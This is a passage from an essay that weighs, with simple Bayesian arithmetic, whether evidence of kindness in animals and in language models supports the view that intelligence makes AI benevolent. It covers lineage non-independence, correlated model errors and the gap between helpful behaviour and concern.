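This narrower claim loses most of its use against the orthogonality thesis because it allows an intelligent mind without social feelings to remain without them, which is what defenders of the thesis say about machines. Anyone applying the claim to an AI would first have to show that the AI is social in the relevant way, not just that it exchanges messages with people.

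### From evolved minds to trained ones

Even a strong belief in the pull applies only to animals. To estimate how likely the pull is in machines, we have to multiply the probability that it exists in evolved minds by the probability that, if it does, it also works in trained ones.

People disagree widely about that probability. *niceness is unnatural* makes much the same case as Yudkowsky and Soares, that human kindness depends on quirks of the human mind, and a reader who agrees might choose 0.1. A reader convinced by *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* might choose 0.9. The results are:

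| Belief in the pull among animals | If it carries over with probability 0.1 | If it carries over with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (simple rival, five lineages) | 7% | 61% |
| 13% (better rival, five lineages) | 1% | 12% |
| 1.5% (octopuses added) | 0.2% | 1.4% |

These are probabilities that intelligence by itself will tend to make AI kind, not that AI will be kind. The essay on attractor basins also relies on what models learn from human text, which is a reason to expect kind machines but shouldn't raise these probabilities.

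A tendency toward concern for others might also be limited to companions, as it mostly is in animals. An estimate of how likely machines are to care about people therefore needs to include the probability that their concern would extend to people, and each added condition can only lower the overall probability.

### Common errors

People can easily overestimate the strength of the argument from animals by counting related species as separate cases, counting language models as new lineages, or treating helpful behaviour as proof of concern for others.

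Suppose someone lists ten kind mammal species and uses the simple ratio of 1.8 for each. The combined ratio is about 357, which raises a 10% belief to 98%. If all ten inherited their concern from one early mammal, the correct ratio is 1.8, which raises the belief to only 17%. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) show in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* that statistical corrections for ancestry don't always prevent this mistake. They simulated two unrelated traits in two large groups of species, with one sudden change to both traits at the base of one group. Standard methods often indicated that the traits were connected, though a single ancient event had produced the whole pattern. Uyeda and colleagues give the origin of milk as an example of a one-off change that may have set off many others. This example is a problem for the argument from animals because many of the species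 it most often cites are mammals.

Language models have a family tree too. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs one from how similarly the models behave, and it roughly matches the order in which companies developed them. Even models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes is

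k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. For nine models this comes to 2.18, and with the same correlation no number of models could exceed about 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three are worth about 1.2.

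Better models may be even less independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The text that models share could explain this, even if intelligence doesn't make minds converge. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers from four model families about 300 writing systems, found that the families leaned the same way on the same features, and attributes this to the web text they have in common. If nine models that behave kindly were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, they would raise a 10% belief to 96%, but if they only copied human kindness, they should leave it at 10%.

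Ants that free trapped nest-mates are a good reason not to infer motives from behaviour. Biologists count an act as rescue if the victim is in immediate danger, the help suits the situation, the helper takes a risk or is left worse off, and the helper gains no direct benefit. None of these conditions concerns the helper's motive. According to *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, researchers have found rescue in 25 ant species.

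We can also quantify this mistake. Suppose an animal with concern always helps in a test, and an animal without it helps half the time for another reason, such as wanting company. The chance of seeing help is 0.95 under the pull hypothesis (0.9, plus half of the remaining 0.1) and 0.75 under the simple rival. The ratio for each helpful lineage falls from 1.8 to about 1.27, and five such lineages raise a 10% belief to 27% instead of 68%.
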